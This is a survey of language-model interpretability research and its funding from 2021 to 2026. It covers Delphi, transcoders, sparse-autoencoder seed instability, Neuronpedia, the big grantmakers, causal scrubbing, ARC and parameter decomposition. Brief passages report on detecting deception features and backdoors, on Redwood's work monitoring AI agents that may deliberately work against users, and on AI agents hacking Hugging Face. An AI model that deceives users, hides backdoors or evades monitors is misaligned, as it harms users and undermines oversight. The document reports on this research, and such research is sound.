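EleutherAI's Delphi library is a tool for automated interpretability. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* to record where each feature was active in 10 million tokens of text. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote a description of each feature from 40 short passages with the active tokens marked.

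The team proposed several ways to score the descriptions. In "detection", a scoring model decides which passages activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it decides whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Scoring 100,000 features with Llama cost an estimated $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, against at least $3,600 for the older method of predicting a feature's strength at every token. Fuzzing also agreed best with human ratings of 81 descriptions, with a correlation of 0.69.

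Descriptions based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly are precise but miss its weaker uses, while descriptions based on a wider sample can be too vague to be useful. Some features are easier to describe by their effects. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B made the model write words about reputation, but no simple pattern in the input explained when it was active. The team therefore added a test that alters a feature and checks whether the description fits the resulting text. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) improved on single-attempt descriptions by having an AI agent propose competing explanations and write new prompts to test them.

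Another library, Sparsify, trains sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Instead of penalizing the number of active features, it keeps the k strongest and sets the rest to zero, a rule called TopK. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, also tried a "skip transcoder", which adds a plain linear path around the features:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

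On Pythia 160M with 32 active features, fuzzing accuracy was 74.6% for the sparse autoencoder, 85.4% for an ordinary transcoder and 86.4% for the skip transcoder. Replacing the original part with each copy raised the model's prediction error by 1.10%, 1.23% and 0.73%, respectively. The team recommended that researchers switch to transcoders for these parts of a network. Its measurements support this, but the skip transcoder's linear path does some of the computation without labeled features, and the team left the analysis of that path for later.

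Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, paid for both the Delphi and the transcoder research, and CoreWeave provided the computing.

### The same data, different features

Training an autoencoder starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the seed.

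The features come out in no particular order, so the researchers used an algorithm to find the closest overall pairing between runs. Each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for writing it back into the activations. The researchers counted a feature as shared if both directions gave the same match, with a similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions score 1). Only 42% of the features met this standard. In a larger autoencoder for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30% did. Adding more runs increased the share of features with a match only slowly. Among nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

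Many of the unshared features were hard to describe, but some were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest partner in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of words. An older type of autoencoder that penalizes feature strengths was more consistent than the TopK type. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with autoencoder size.

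Some researchers had hoped to list every feature in a model, which might let them verify claims such as that it will never lie. A single autoencoder can't support such a claim, because training with another random seed might have revealed a deception feature missing from its list. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a complete list of what it "truly" uses. Their finding weakens claims about a particular feature much less, since researchers can still test those by steering.

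*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the result is less serious than it looks. The features that reappeared across seeds contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable features mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Groups of them also spanned the same low-dimensional subspaces of the activations in different runs, even though the individual features differed.

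### Neuronpedia and Decode Research

Neuronpedia is a public website where people can look up a model's features without first training an autoencoder. They can read a feature's description, see the passages that activate it most strongly, test it on their own text and use it to steer a model. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the site in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that it became a game with pixel art and leaderboards, and that players wrote more than 10,000 descriptions of neurons, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 Lin closed the game, which served only one narrow research question, and worked with the researcher Joseph Bloom to turn the site into a general research tool.

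Bloom, Lin and Curt Tigges worked together as Decode Research, the nonprofit behind Neuronpedia. Decode also raises donations for SAELens, a library for training and studying sparse autoencoders. One of the team's largest jobs was creating 40 million feature pages for Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2.

By late 2026 Neuronpedia held more than five terabytes of data and let users search 50 million features. Companies that have released work there include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and Goodfire, whose autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B is on the site. The site also received Delphi's descriptions of Gemma and Llama features and an autoencoder from EleutherAI. Neuronpedia first collaborated with Anthropic in June 2025, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*. More collaborations followed in 2026, including the Jacobian lens and a method that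 translates activations into text.

Ready-made tools save outside researchers a good deal of work. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, used Jacobian lenses from Neuronpedia for its Qwen and Llama models. The site's Gemma lens was for the base model, so the researchers had to fit their own for the version trained to follow instructions.

### Paying for upkeep

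In early 2024, Lin estimated that Neuronpedia needed at least $250,000 a year. Its funding request, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, budgets $90,000 for taxes, $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and databases, $3,000 a month for contractors and other help, and the rest for Lin's living costs. Lin was doing every job on the site and working more than 70 hours a week. The grants ran out that February, and Lin paid the bills personally until the Long-Term Future Fund provided funding.

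Austin Chen made an early Manifund grant of $2,500 to Neuronpedia, and guessed that the work already done would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 at market rates. Decode's later request for the Gemma Scope pages covered only the computing for that task, not engineers to maintain the site afterwards. Open Philanthropy and Anthropic have since begun supporting Neuronpedia too. Anthropic's money helps keep a public tool running, but makes the site partly dependent on a company whose research it publishes.

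Lin made the code public in March 2025 so that other researchers could add what their own projects needed. The team spent about two months preparing it and paused most major changes during that time. They expected to keep doing most of the work in collaborations for a while, because outsiders did not yet know the code.

EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. PyPI, the main public library of Python software, lists six EleutherAI packages, including Delphi, Sparsify and the LEACE code. The institute also maintains training software, datasets and a widely used program for testing language models. It now divides its work into open-source AI, science and safety. Interpretability no longer has its own heading, but the science group studies how models' internal structures develop. Because users can train open-weight models further,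 the safety group works on protections that survive this training. EleutherAI and the nonprofit FAR.AI run a program on making open-weight models safer during their initial training. EleutherAI's summer program pairs newcomers with mentors on open research projects.

At Neuronpedia, Lin rebuilt the software that reads and alters models' activations. Lin's *Introducing: interp-engine* (2026) reports that the new software processes more than 40 times as much text per second as a standard library when running DeepSeek V4 Flash, a large Chinese model. The team built it with AI assistance and checked its output on more than 50 models. Lin made it free to use and expects to keep it up to date because Neuronpedia runs on it.

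## Philanthropic and public funding and its effect on research agendas, 2021 to 2026

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. It paid for EleutherAI's work on Delphi and transcoders. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have provided most of its money, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

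### The 2021 request for proposals

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in four areas of AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably try to do what their designers intended. One of the four was interpretability. Beckstead and Bergal, who ran the call, offered up to $1 million per project for at most two years. Applicants had to explain how success would make AI systems less likely to take power from people, and grantees had to report their progress every six months. The grants were not renewable, but Open Philanthropy might invite the best grantees to apply for larger, longer ones.

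Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote the interpretability part, which Bergal and Beckstead (2021) published as *Interpretability*. Olah wanted projects that translate a network's weights into algorithms people can understand. He preferred a rigorous account of a small part of a network to a looser account of the whole, and he ruled out methods that assume in advance what a network computes. These conditions excluded LIME and SHAP, which don't use the weights. Probes also fit the conditions poorly, because a researcher has to choose a property before training a probe to detect it.

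The long-term goal was to understand one modern network completely. The closest candidate in 2021 was the image classifier InceptionV1, in which researchers understood about 30% of the neurons. The largest circuit they had reverse engineered had about 50,000 weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a language model. Olah also asked whether researchers could "unfold" a network whose neurons respond to several unrelated things into a larger one whose neurons don't. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers applied to language models two years later, are an attempt to do roughly that.

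Open Philanthropy has published two versions of the results. The earlier one, *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, gives a total of $14,459,002 for all four directions and a few other projects. In a March 2024 update, Open Philanthropy raised the total to $15,700,072 and named five interpretability recipients, all at universities: David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Surya Ganguli and Roger Grosse. Neither version divides the money by topic. If the 23 recipients on the later list had received equal amounts, interpretability's share would have been about $3.4 million, but the grants probably varied a good deal.

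### FTX and the smaller funders

The foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund, a much faster source of money, in February 2022. Nick Beckstead, who had just run the 2021 call with Asya Bergal, co-wrote the fund's June progress report (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*). By mid-2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including about $20 million for AI. Future Fund (2022) gives no separate figure for interpretability. The fund also gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours.

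FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, which ended the Future Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants to individuals and new projects, raised its standards at the end of 2022 because less money was available for such work. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimated that the new standard would have excluded 28% of the fund's earlier 2022 grants. Applications rose from 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023. By July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that met its new standard.

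Some of the fund's small grants went to people who later ran larger projects. Joseph Bloom received $50,000 to study circuits in models that choose actions in simple simulated environments, and later worked on Neuronpedia with Decode Research. Evaluators expected Bloom to look for an engineering job at a safety organization without the grant, so it may have kept him in independent research. AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* describes a nine-month stipend for Hobbhahn, who later founded Apollo Research. It is much harder to tell whether Decode or Apollo would exist without these grants.

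Manifund, which began in 2023, also uses regrantors, with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. In late 2023 four of them gave $143,200 to a group that wanted to study how structure forms inside a network during training. The group became the nonprofit Timaeus and later received $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes from the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn. Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, thinks Timaeus would probably have found other money, but months later. Jesse Hoogland, who led the group, said that because the grants were public, other funders could see who was backing the work and why. Richardson works for Manifund and chose this example as a success, so it is not typical.

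### The 2025 call and the new name

Open Philanthropy's larger *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for 21 areas of technical AI safety research, with most grants between $50,000 and $5 million. Seven areas were about model transparency. Staff starred eight of the 21 areas as favorites. The only transparency area among them was practical applications of "white-box" techniques, which use a model's internals. Another favorite, estimating how often a model will misbehave in very rare cases, also uses these techniques. Staff discouraged proposals for new, more transparent kinds of language model.

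They gave a blunt reason for concentrating on applications. Researchers had found few cases in which interpretability beat "black-box" methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the 21 areas, describes two examples:

- One team steered a model with sparse autoencoder features to reduce bias, and did no better than a team could with well-written prompts.
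- Another team estimated the probability of rare outputs, and found that a sampling method beat one based on the model's activations.

Applicants in this area therefore had to compare their method with the strongest black-box alternative. Combining the two could also count as a success.

The staff still wanted basic research on features, but hoped to diversify beyond sparse autoencoders, which were by then the most widely studied approach. They preferred new techniques to small changes that improve a score on an established test. In 2021, by contrast, a researcher could qualify by rigorously explaining a small part of a network, even if the explanation had no immediate use.

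Coefficient Giving (2025) announced its new name on November 18, 2025, saying it wanted to help more donors. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed over $1 billion to all causes that year, over 50% more than in 2024. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a research center on philanthropy, that more than $200 million of this came from donors other than her and Moskovitz.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) counts about $400 million in public AI safety grants from Coefficient in 2025, roughly 70% of the giving it lists. The next largest amounts are $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises donors, and $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These figures include best guesses and may count some money twice, but Coefficient's lead is too large for such errors to erase.

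Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, opened a pilot program for interpretability in 2026. It offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for methods that detect and reduce deceptive behavior in AI models, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*. Some philanthropic money was moving toward interpretability a year after Open Philanthropy had expressed doubts about its usefulness. The aim was much narrower than in 2021, though Olah had also listed deliberate deception among the questions he most wanted researchers to study.

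### Grants that name interpretability

The table below lists grants that funders described as interpretability research. Most are in Open Philanthropy's database, including *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, also lists *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research*, and Longterm Wiki reproduces *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research*.

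| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Date and length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | EleutherAI (Nora Belrose) | $2,642,273 | Four years | Open Philanthropy |
| Open Philanthropy | Northeastern University (David Bau) | $1,095,017 | 2024, two years | Open Philanthropy |
| Open Philanthropy | Harvard University (Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas) | $1,000,000 | January 2024, two years | Good Ventures |
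| Open Philanthropy | Stanford University (Christopher Potts) | $743,500 | April 2025 | Longterm Wiki |
| Open Philanthropy | Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group (Atticus Geiger) | $737,000 | Two years | Open Philanthropy |
| Open Philanthropy | Northeastern University (David Bau) | $562,128 | November 2022, two years | Open Philanthropy |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Alexander Turner | $220,000 | 2022–23, one year | Bergal and colleagues |
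| Long-Term Future Fund | Leap Laboratories | $195,000 | 2022–23, one year | Bergal and colleagues |
| Manifund regrantors | The group that became Timaeus | $143,200 | Late 2023 | Richardson |
| Open Philanthropy | Northeastern University | $116,072 | September 2023 | Open Philanthropy |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Joseph Bloom | $50,000 | 2022–23 | Bergal and colleagues |

These grants total about $7.5 million. Open Philanthropy also made smaller grants, including $70,000 to Neel Nanda for independent research and $50,000 to FAR.AI, the nonprofit that works with EleutherAI on safer open-weight models.

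A list like this can't give a reliable total, because funders record who received a grant but not how the recipient divided it among topics. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reports a three-year grant of $28,675,000 for a larger technical team, a governance team, an internship program and related costs. If FAR.AI spent a quarter of this on interpretability, that amount would nearly equal the table's total. Open Philanthropy also gave MATS, the training program for safety researchers, $660,000 for a group of participants across alignment, interpretability and governance.

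Searching for the word "interpretability" would miss other relevant grants, including two from the Long-Term Future Fund whose descriptions don't contain it. One gave three researchers $125,000 to study why networks develop separate modules, a topic Olah had included in his call. The other, for $150,000, partly funded an attempt to make neurons less likely to respond to several unrelated things. A count of interpretability grants could reasonably include or exclude the $750,000 that Open Philanthropy gave Guide Labs for tools to diagnose errors in AI models and guide their behavior.

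Funders also use different categories for similar work. Open Philanthropy filed a grant for an online course on mechanistic interpretability under capacity building rather than AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Sincxpress Education — Mechanistic Interpretability Course Development*. Fifty-two recipients of Long-Term Future Fund grants, worth $1.41 million, asked not to appear in the fund's public report. Adding up funders' totals can also count the same money twice. For example, FAR.AI makes grants to other researchers from $12 million it received from Open Philanthropy, so the money appears both as a grant to FAR.AI and as grants to those researchers.

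### How funders influence the research

Between 2021 and 2025, Open Philanthropy shifted from asking for research on how neural networks work to asking for research on how knowledge of their internals can be used. This gave anyone who wanted a grant a reason to shift their research in the same direction.

In the documented cases, however, researchers usually had the ideas before funders supported them. Olah wrote the 2021 text himself, and his examples came from published research on image classifiers. The 2025 staff justified their emphasis on practical uses by citing experiments in which interpretability had already produced disappointing results. The Harvard grants also followed existing research. Giving What We Can's *AI interpretability research at Harvard University*, on a separate $110,000 grant to Wattenberg and Viégas, cites Wattenberg's key role in the 2022 superposition experiments.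 Funders seem to have had more influence on how many people could pursue an idea than on which ideas came up.

The wording of a funding call may also change what applicants propose more than what they research. Caleb Parikh, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, described the problem while evaluating a request from the company Conjecture for workshop funding. An organization that can spend its other money freely has an incentive to request a grant for the project most attractive to the funder, even if it would have paid for that project anyway. It can then spend the money saved on something the funder likes less. A professor with one grant and two students is much less able to do this than a large nonprofit.

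The length of a grant can also affect what researchers choose to study. Two years may be too short for a project that could easily fail, and a researcher who must soon apply again has a reason to choose safer work. Bau's group at Northeastern is a mild example. It won money in the 2021 call, and Northeastern received three more interpretability grants by the end of 2024. The repeated applications must have taken time, but the group stayed in the field. EleutherAI's four-year grant gave Belrose more security. She later co-wrote the study showing that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, an awkward result for anyone whose research program relied on autoencoders. Other teams have published negative results with less secure funding, so her case is only weak evidence that longer grants make researchers more candid.

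Leap Laboratories received a one-year charitable grant of $195,000. Its founder, Jessica Rumbelow, wanted to automate interpretability methods for many kinds of model and planned to support long-term research through commercial uses, according to AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow*. She already had this commercial plan when she applied, so the grant's short term did not cause it. But the grant alone would not have supported the research for long.

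Evaluators may also favor results they can check quickly. Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins had discovered strings of text, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", that language models handled strangely. Matthew Gray, who evaluated the application, was excited mainly by this work and considered easy verification one of the main benefits of interpretability research. Olah had recommended searching for new features and circuits as a starter project, partly because it reliably produces something interesting. If many newcomers follow that advice, they may describe many features without learning how the whole network works. To prevent a related problem, Open Philanthropy's staff warned in 2025 against small improvements on established tests, though they also asked for more benchmarks.

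Turner's grant is a counterexample. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated it, disagreed strongly with the direction of most of Turner's alignment research and was not very excited about the theory that the grant supported. He recommended it anyway because Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected from an approach that Habryka thought would probably fail. Habryka also thought it was more important to reward work that might prove him wrong than work whose effects he could predict. The fund separately gave Turner's team $115,411 for research on steering.

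The strongest evidence of influence is how few people make the decisions. Bergal helped run the 2021 call and chaired the Long-Term Future Fund while working at Open Philanthropy, which supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. She stressed that she evaluated the fund's applications in a personal capacity and that a rejection by one funder did not predict a rejection by the other. Even so, applicants to both relied on overlapping money and judgment. The fund wanted to become more independent, and Open Philanthropy agreed to add $2 for every $1 from small donors, up to $3.5 million, during the transition.

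Personal recommendations can narrow the field further. Open Philanthropy gave Leap $230,000 mainly because an outside technical adviser recommended it, according to Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research*. FAR.AI lacks evaluators, so its program considers only researchers whom established experts nominate (FAR.AI, *Grantmaking*). The program's 2025 staff admitted that their list favored areas their evaluators knew and was not an objective ranking. Such shortcuts save time and may be accurate, but they make it harder for someone outside the network to get money for an unfamiliar idea.

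Regrantors are a partial remedy. The Future Fund reported that it would not otherwise have known about most of the projects its regrantors chose, but regrantors still rely on people they know. Evan Hubinger, one of the four who backed the future Timaeus team, had mentored Hoogland at MATS. Richardson considers this an advantage, because Hubinger knew things about the project that an outside donor could not. This reliance on personal connections is also a reason to doubt that more grantmakers will automatically bring in very different researchers.

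### The money from AI companies

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith in September 2026 that donors might soon give away about $40 billion more a year. He based this on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who expected stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI to create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Donors who spent 10% of that each year would give $37 billion. Berger compared the result to four or five Gates Foundations, but said it would be less than 10% of all US philanthropy.

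The money would go to every kind of cause, and interpretability might receive very little of it. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger put the assets at perhaps $400 billion at current valuations and considered Ransohoff's numbers reasonable only as rough orders of magnitude. The forecast is directly proportional to those valuations. If the companies' shares lost half their value, donors who spent 10% a year would give about $20 billion a year, or $10 billion if they spent only 5%. Both listings were only planned when Berger spoke to Smith. Berger said Coefficient had almost no idea how much of the money it would handle, because Anthropic's donors are separate individuals.

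Some of the growth was already visible in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin* expects Coefficient to give $1 billion for AI safety that year and the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million. The foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025. The bulletin also expects $350 million from Longview, a rougher estimate that assumes the second half of the year will match the first.

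Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on their value. Her main example is Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit that received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside organization to analyze the attack. Berger said this kind of expertise clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

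The example supports part of Stan's argument. Coefficient made the grant before either company had listed, and most of the money it has given away came from a fortune made at Facebook, so a fall in AI valuations would not have prevented it. The argument is stronger for the new donors. If nonprofits hire staff because they expect gifts from these donors, a fall in share prices could force cuts like those that followed FTX's collapse. The cuts could come just when an AI company was in trouble and outside scrutiny was most useful.

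The new donors may also have a conflict of interest, because those who hold Anthropic shares could lose money if a nonprofit they support found a serious fault in one of Anthropic's models. Berger rejected the description of Coefficient as "the Anthropic Foundation" and said Coefficient does not have the same personal stakes as the companies' leaders. Coefficient's older funding gives it some protection from pressure by any one donor, but a small nonprofit that relied on a few Anthropic shareholders would have much less.

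Public money would not depend on share prices in the same way. Berger noted that the US, the UK and other countries have set up government institutes for AI safety, but that they have struggled to keep staff. He expects philanthropy to pay for technical expertise until governments are ready to regulate, and thinks regulators could later hire the people it trains. Apollo followed a similar path. A charitable fund supported its founder's early research, and Apollo later became a partner of the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which let the government use that expertise.

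## Small research groups built around one idea, 2021 to 2026

Philanthropic grants let several small groups each spend years on one idea for understanding neural networks. Redwood Research built a test for explanations of what a network does, then came to doubt the explanations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to estimate a network's behavior from its structure, without running it on examples. A team at Apollo Research split networks' weights, rather than their activations, into parts. Timaeus studies the geometry of the weights that fit the data well.

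### Redwood Research and causal scrubbing

Researchers who claim that a circuit performs some task usually test the claim by disabling parts of the network, for example by setting an activation to zero or to its average, and checking whether the network does worse. Redwood Research's interpretability team considered such tests too loose, because they varied from project to project and because a network with an activation stuck at zero is not quite the network the researcher wanted to explain. In 2022, eight researchers proposed an alternative in Redwood's *Causal Scrubbing*.

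Any explanation of a network implies that some changes to its activations should make no difference. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these changes as it can at the same time and measures how much worse the network performs. Suppose a network receives three numbers and should answer "true" if either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher thinks that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part C does nothing useful. To test this on the input (5, 6, 7), the algorithm does the following:

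1. For part A, it picks another input whose first number is also greater than 3, such as (8, 0, 4), and uses A's activation from that input.
2. For part B, it separately picks an input whose second number is greater than 3.
3. For part C, it picks any input at random.
4. It computes the network's output from this mixture and compares it with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

If the explanation is right, the mixture should work as well as the original activations. The score is

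performance recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original)

where L_original is the network's normal error, L_scrubbed is its error on the mixtures, and L_random is its error when the correct answers are shuffled. A score of 100% means that the replacements did no harm.

The team first tried this on a small network that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Attention heads are parts of a network that move information between positions in a text. The team believed that two heads checked whether the string started with an opening parenthesis and had as many opening as closing parentheses, and that a third checked the nesting. It then added claims about how the heads made these checks.

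| Explanation tested | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| What the three heads do, and how the first two do it | 88% |
| What the three heads do, and how the third does it | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 72% |

The full explanation let the algorithm combine activations from up to 51 different inputs, so 72% is a respectable score. But it also shows that the explanation was incomplete or partly wrong, even though the network was tiny and its task was simple.

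The results were more troubling for induction, a language model's tendency to continue a sequence it has already seen. If "Marie Curie" appears early in a text and "Marie" appears again, the model predicts "Curie". In the standard account, an attention head in one layer records which token came before each position. A head in the next layer then finds the position that followed the earlier "Marie" and copies its token. In a two-layer model, this account recovered only 35% of the performance, so it left out much of what the model was doing. The team raised the score to 86% by refining the account in three ways. They let the second head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, gave it more information from the first layer, and treated three first-layer heads as special cases.

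A high causal scrubbing score doesn't prove that an explanation is correct. If two features always occur together in the test data, the method can't show which one a part of the network detects. An explanation can also score too well if it leaves out parts of the network that suppress the mechanism it describes.

### Why Redwood left interpretability

It was hard to say how bad the low scores were. In a comment a few months later, one of the researchers regretted having thought the numbers were easy to interpret. A score of 50% could mean an explanation was mostly right but missed some details, or that it was basically wrong.

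In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe a second disappointment. Ryan Greenblatt had tried to work out how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". He picked this question because it accounted for a relatively large part of the models' error, not because it looked easy. He found that the models used many small rules. One might increase attention to a capitalized word, and another might subtract a correction. He found no simple way to write the rules down, and no obvious way to reproduce the models' choices except by training another model.

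Greenblatt concluded that researchers often find a real mechanism and mistake it for the whole explanation because they do not measure how much of the behavior it accounts for. Redwood never published most of this work, so other researchers have had little chance to check it. He also cautions that the results may not fully apply to larger models, though he doubts that larger models are generally easier to explain.

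In December 2022, Buck Shlegeris spent a week-long break in a Redwood training course reconsidering whether mechanistic interpretability made sense. He and Greenblatt had begun listing the problems it was supposed to solve, and for most of them they could think of an easier method. In early 2023, the group was still looking for problems where access to a model's internals would clearly help. One project tried to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers. Simple methods did better than more complicated ones inspired partly by causal scrubbing.

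Shlegeris now wishes that Redwood had never worked on interpretability, but he values causal scrubbing because it persuaded the group to stop. He recommends judging methods that use model internals by how well they perform a practical task rather than by how faithfully they explain a network. Open Philanthropy took a similar position in its 2025 call for proposals. Redwood now works mainly on AI control, which includes ways to monitor AI agents that may be deliberately working against their users.

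Few researchers adopted causal scrubbing. Shlegeris says this is because it takes a lot of work to implement and makes explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that it had worked reasonably well on toy models, and that a published explanation of a network that does modular arithmetic had held up well. The two views are compatible, since very small networks trained on one mathematical task may have short explanations even if language models do not.

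### The Alignment Research Center and estimates without sampling

ARC, whose ideas strongly influenced causal scrubbing, studies heuristic explanations. A heuristic explanation is an argument that gives a best estimate about a network, and new information can improve or overturn it. A mathematical proof would be final, but it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large network.

For example, suppose a network does something dangerous only when two of its neurons are active together, and each is active on 10% of inputs. Without more information, a reasonable estimate is that both are active on 1% of inputs (10% × 10%). If a researcher finds that both neurons respond to the same feature, the estimate should rise, perhaps to nearly 10%. If each neuron responds only when the other's feature is absent, the estimate should fall toward zero. The researcher can make these corrections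 by studying the weights, without running the network on more inputs.

The approach would be most valuable for rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Causal scrubbing would not help much, because it also runs the network on a sample of inputs. An accurate estimate based on the network's structure could reveal the risk before anyone saw a failure.

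ARC's plan also avoids Redwood's main obstacle, at least in principle. Redwood wanted explanations that people could understand. It described ARC as optimistic about having computers search for similar explanations and use them in training, without anyone needing to understand them. Greenblatt's long list of rules for "is" and "was" would then be a smaller problem, since a computer can handle thousands of rules.

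But a computer must still find the rules, and the resulting estimate must beat one from ordinary testing. In the test of rare outputs that Open Philanthropy's staff cited in 2025, sampling did better. Progress on the theory has also been slower than ARC's friends expected. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that Redwood once thought ARC might come close to a good solution to the alignment problem within a couple of months.

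### Apollo Research and parameter decomposition

Apollo's interpretability team agreed that existing explanations were inadequate, but blamed the way researchers divided up networks. Researchers use sparse autoencoders and transcoders to look for patterns in activations, which change with every input. A model's weights, or parameters, stay the same after training and determine what the model computes. Goodfire explains in its introduction to the team's later work that reading a model's activations does not immediately explain the computations that produced them.

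Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed splitting the weights themselves. They put all of a network's weights into one long list θ and wrote it as a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component P has one entry for every weight in θ. Suppose a model stores the fact that the sky is blue in small adjustments to weights in several layers. One component could contain all these adjustments and zeros everywhere else. Removing it should change the model's answer to a question about the sky, but not its answer to a question about football.

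There are endless ways to write a list as a sum, so the team looked for components that met three conditions:

- Together they add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- Each is as simple as possible, which in practice means that it involves few layers and few directions in the activations.

The team called its first method attribution-based parameter decomposition. For each input, the method estimates how much every component affects the output, keeps only the most important ones, and trains them to reproduce the original output. The team tested it on three toy networks whose correct components were already known. One stored more features than it had neurons, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread its computations over several layers. The method found the correct components in all three, with small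 errors.

These were good tests of the idea because autoencoders don't offer a known right answer for comparison. They were also very easy compared with a language model. Each component was as large as the whole network, so splitting a network into 1,000 components would take about 1,000 times the network's memory.

### Splitting up a language model

By April 2026 three of the five researchers had moved to Goodfire and applied a third version of the method to a language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used a model with 67 million weights and four layers, which they had trained on part of the Pile. To save memory, they split each of its weight matrices W into much smaller pieces:

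W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each piece is just two lists of numbers, v and u. The list v determines which direction in the activations the piece responds to, and u determines what it adds to the result. A second network uses the model's activations to give each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for the current token. The researchers multiply each piece by a number m between g and 1, so a piece with an importance of 1 stays as it is, while one with an importance of 0 can be weakened by any amount or removed.

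The model should give nearly the same output whatever combination of unimportant pieces the researchers weaken. Removing them all together is not a sufficient test, because two pieces might cancel each other out, so that removing both would do no harm but removing only one would. A looser test would also accept a decomposition with a separate piece for every passage in the training data, each reproducing the right output for that passage alone, which would explain nothing about how the model works.

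Nobody can test every combination, so the researchers used random ones during training and had an algorithm search for the most damaging ones. They named the method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) after this search.

The decomposition could have used up to 38,912 pieces, but only about 10,000 did anything. The model needed an average of 205 per token. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different pieces in place. The last column gives the share of its original training the model had completed when it performed equally well.

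| Pieces used | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |

Researchers who explain the model using only the pieces it supposedly needs are explaining something that performs like a model with about an eighth of the training. That is a large loss, but other methods have it too. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a figure of 10% of the training for GPT-4 when a sparse autoencoder replaces just one layer, though the models are so different that the comparison is rough at best.

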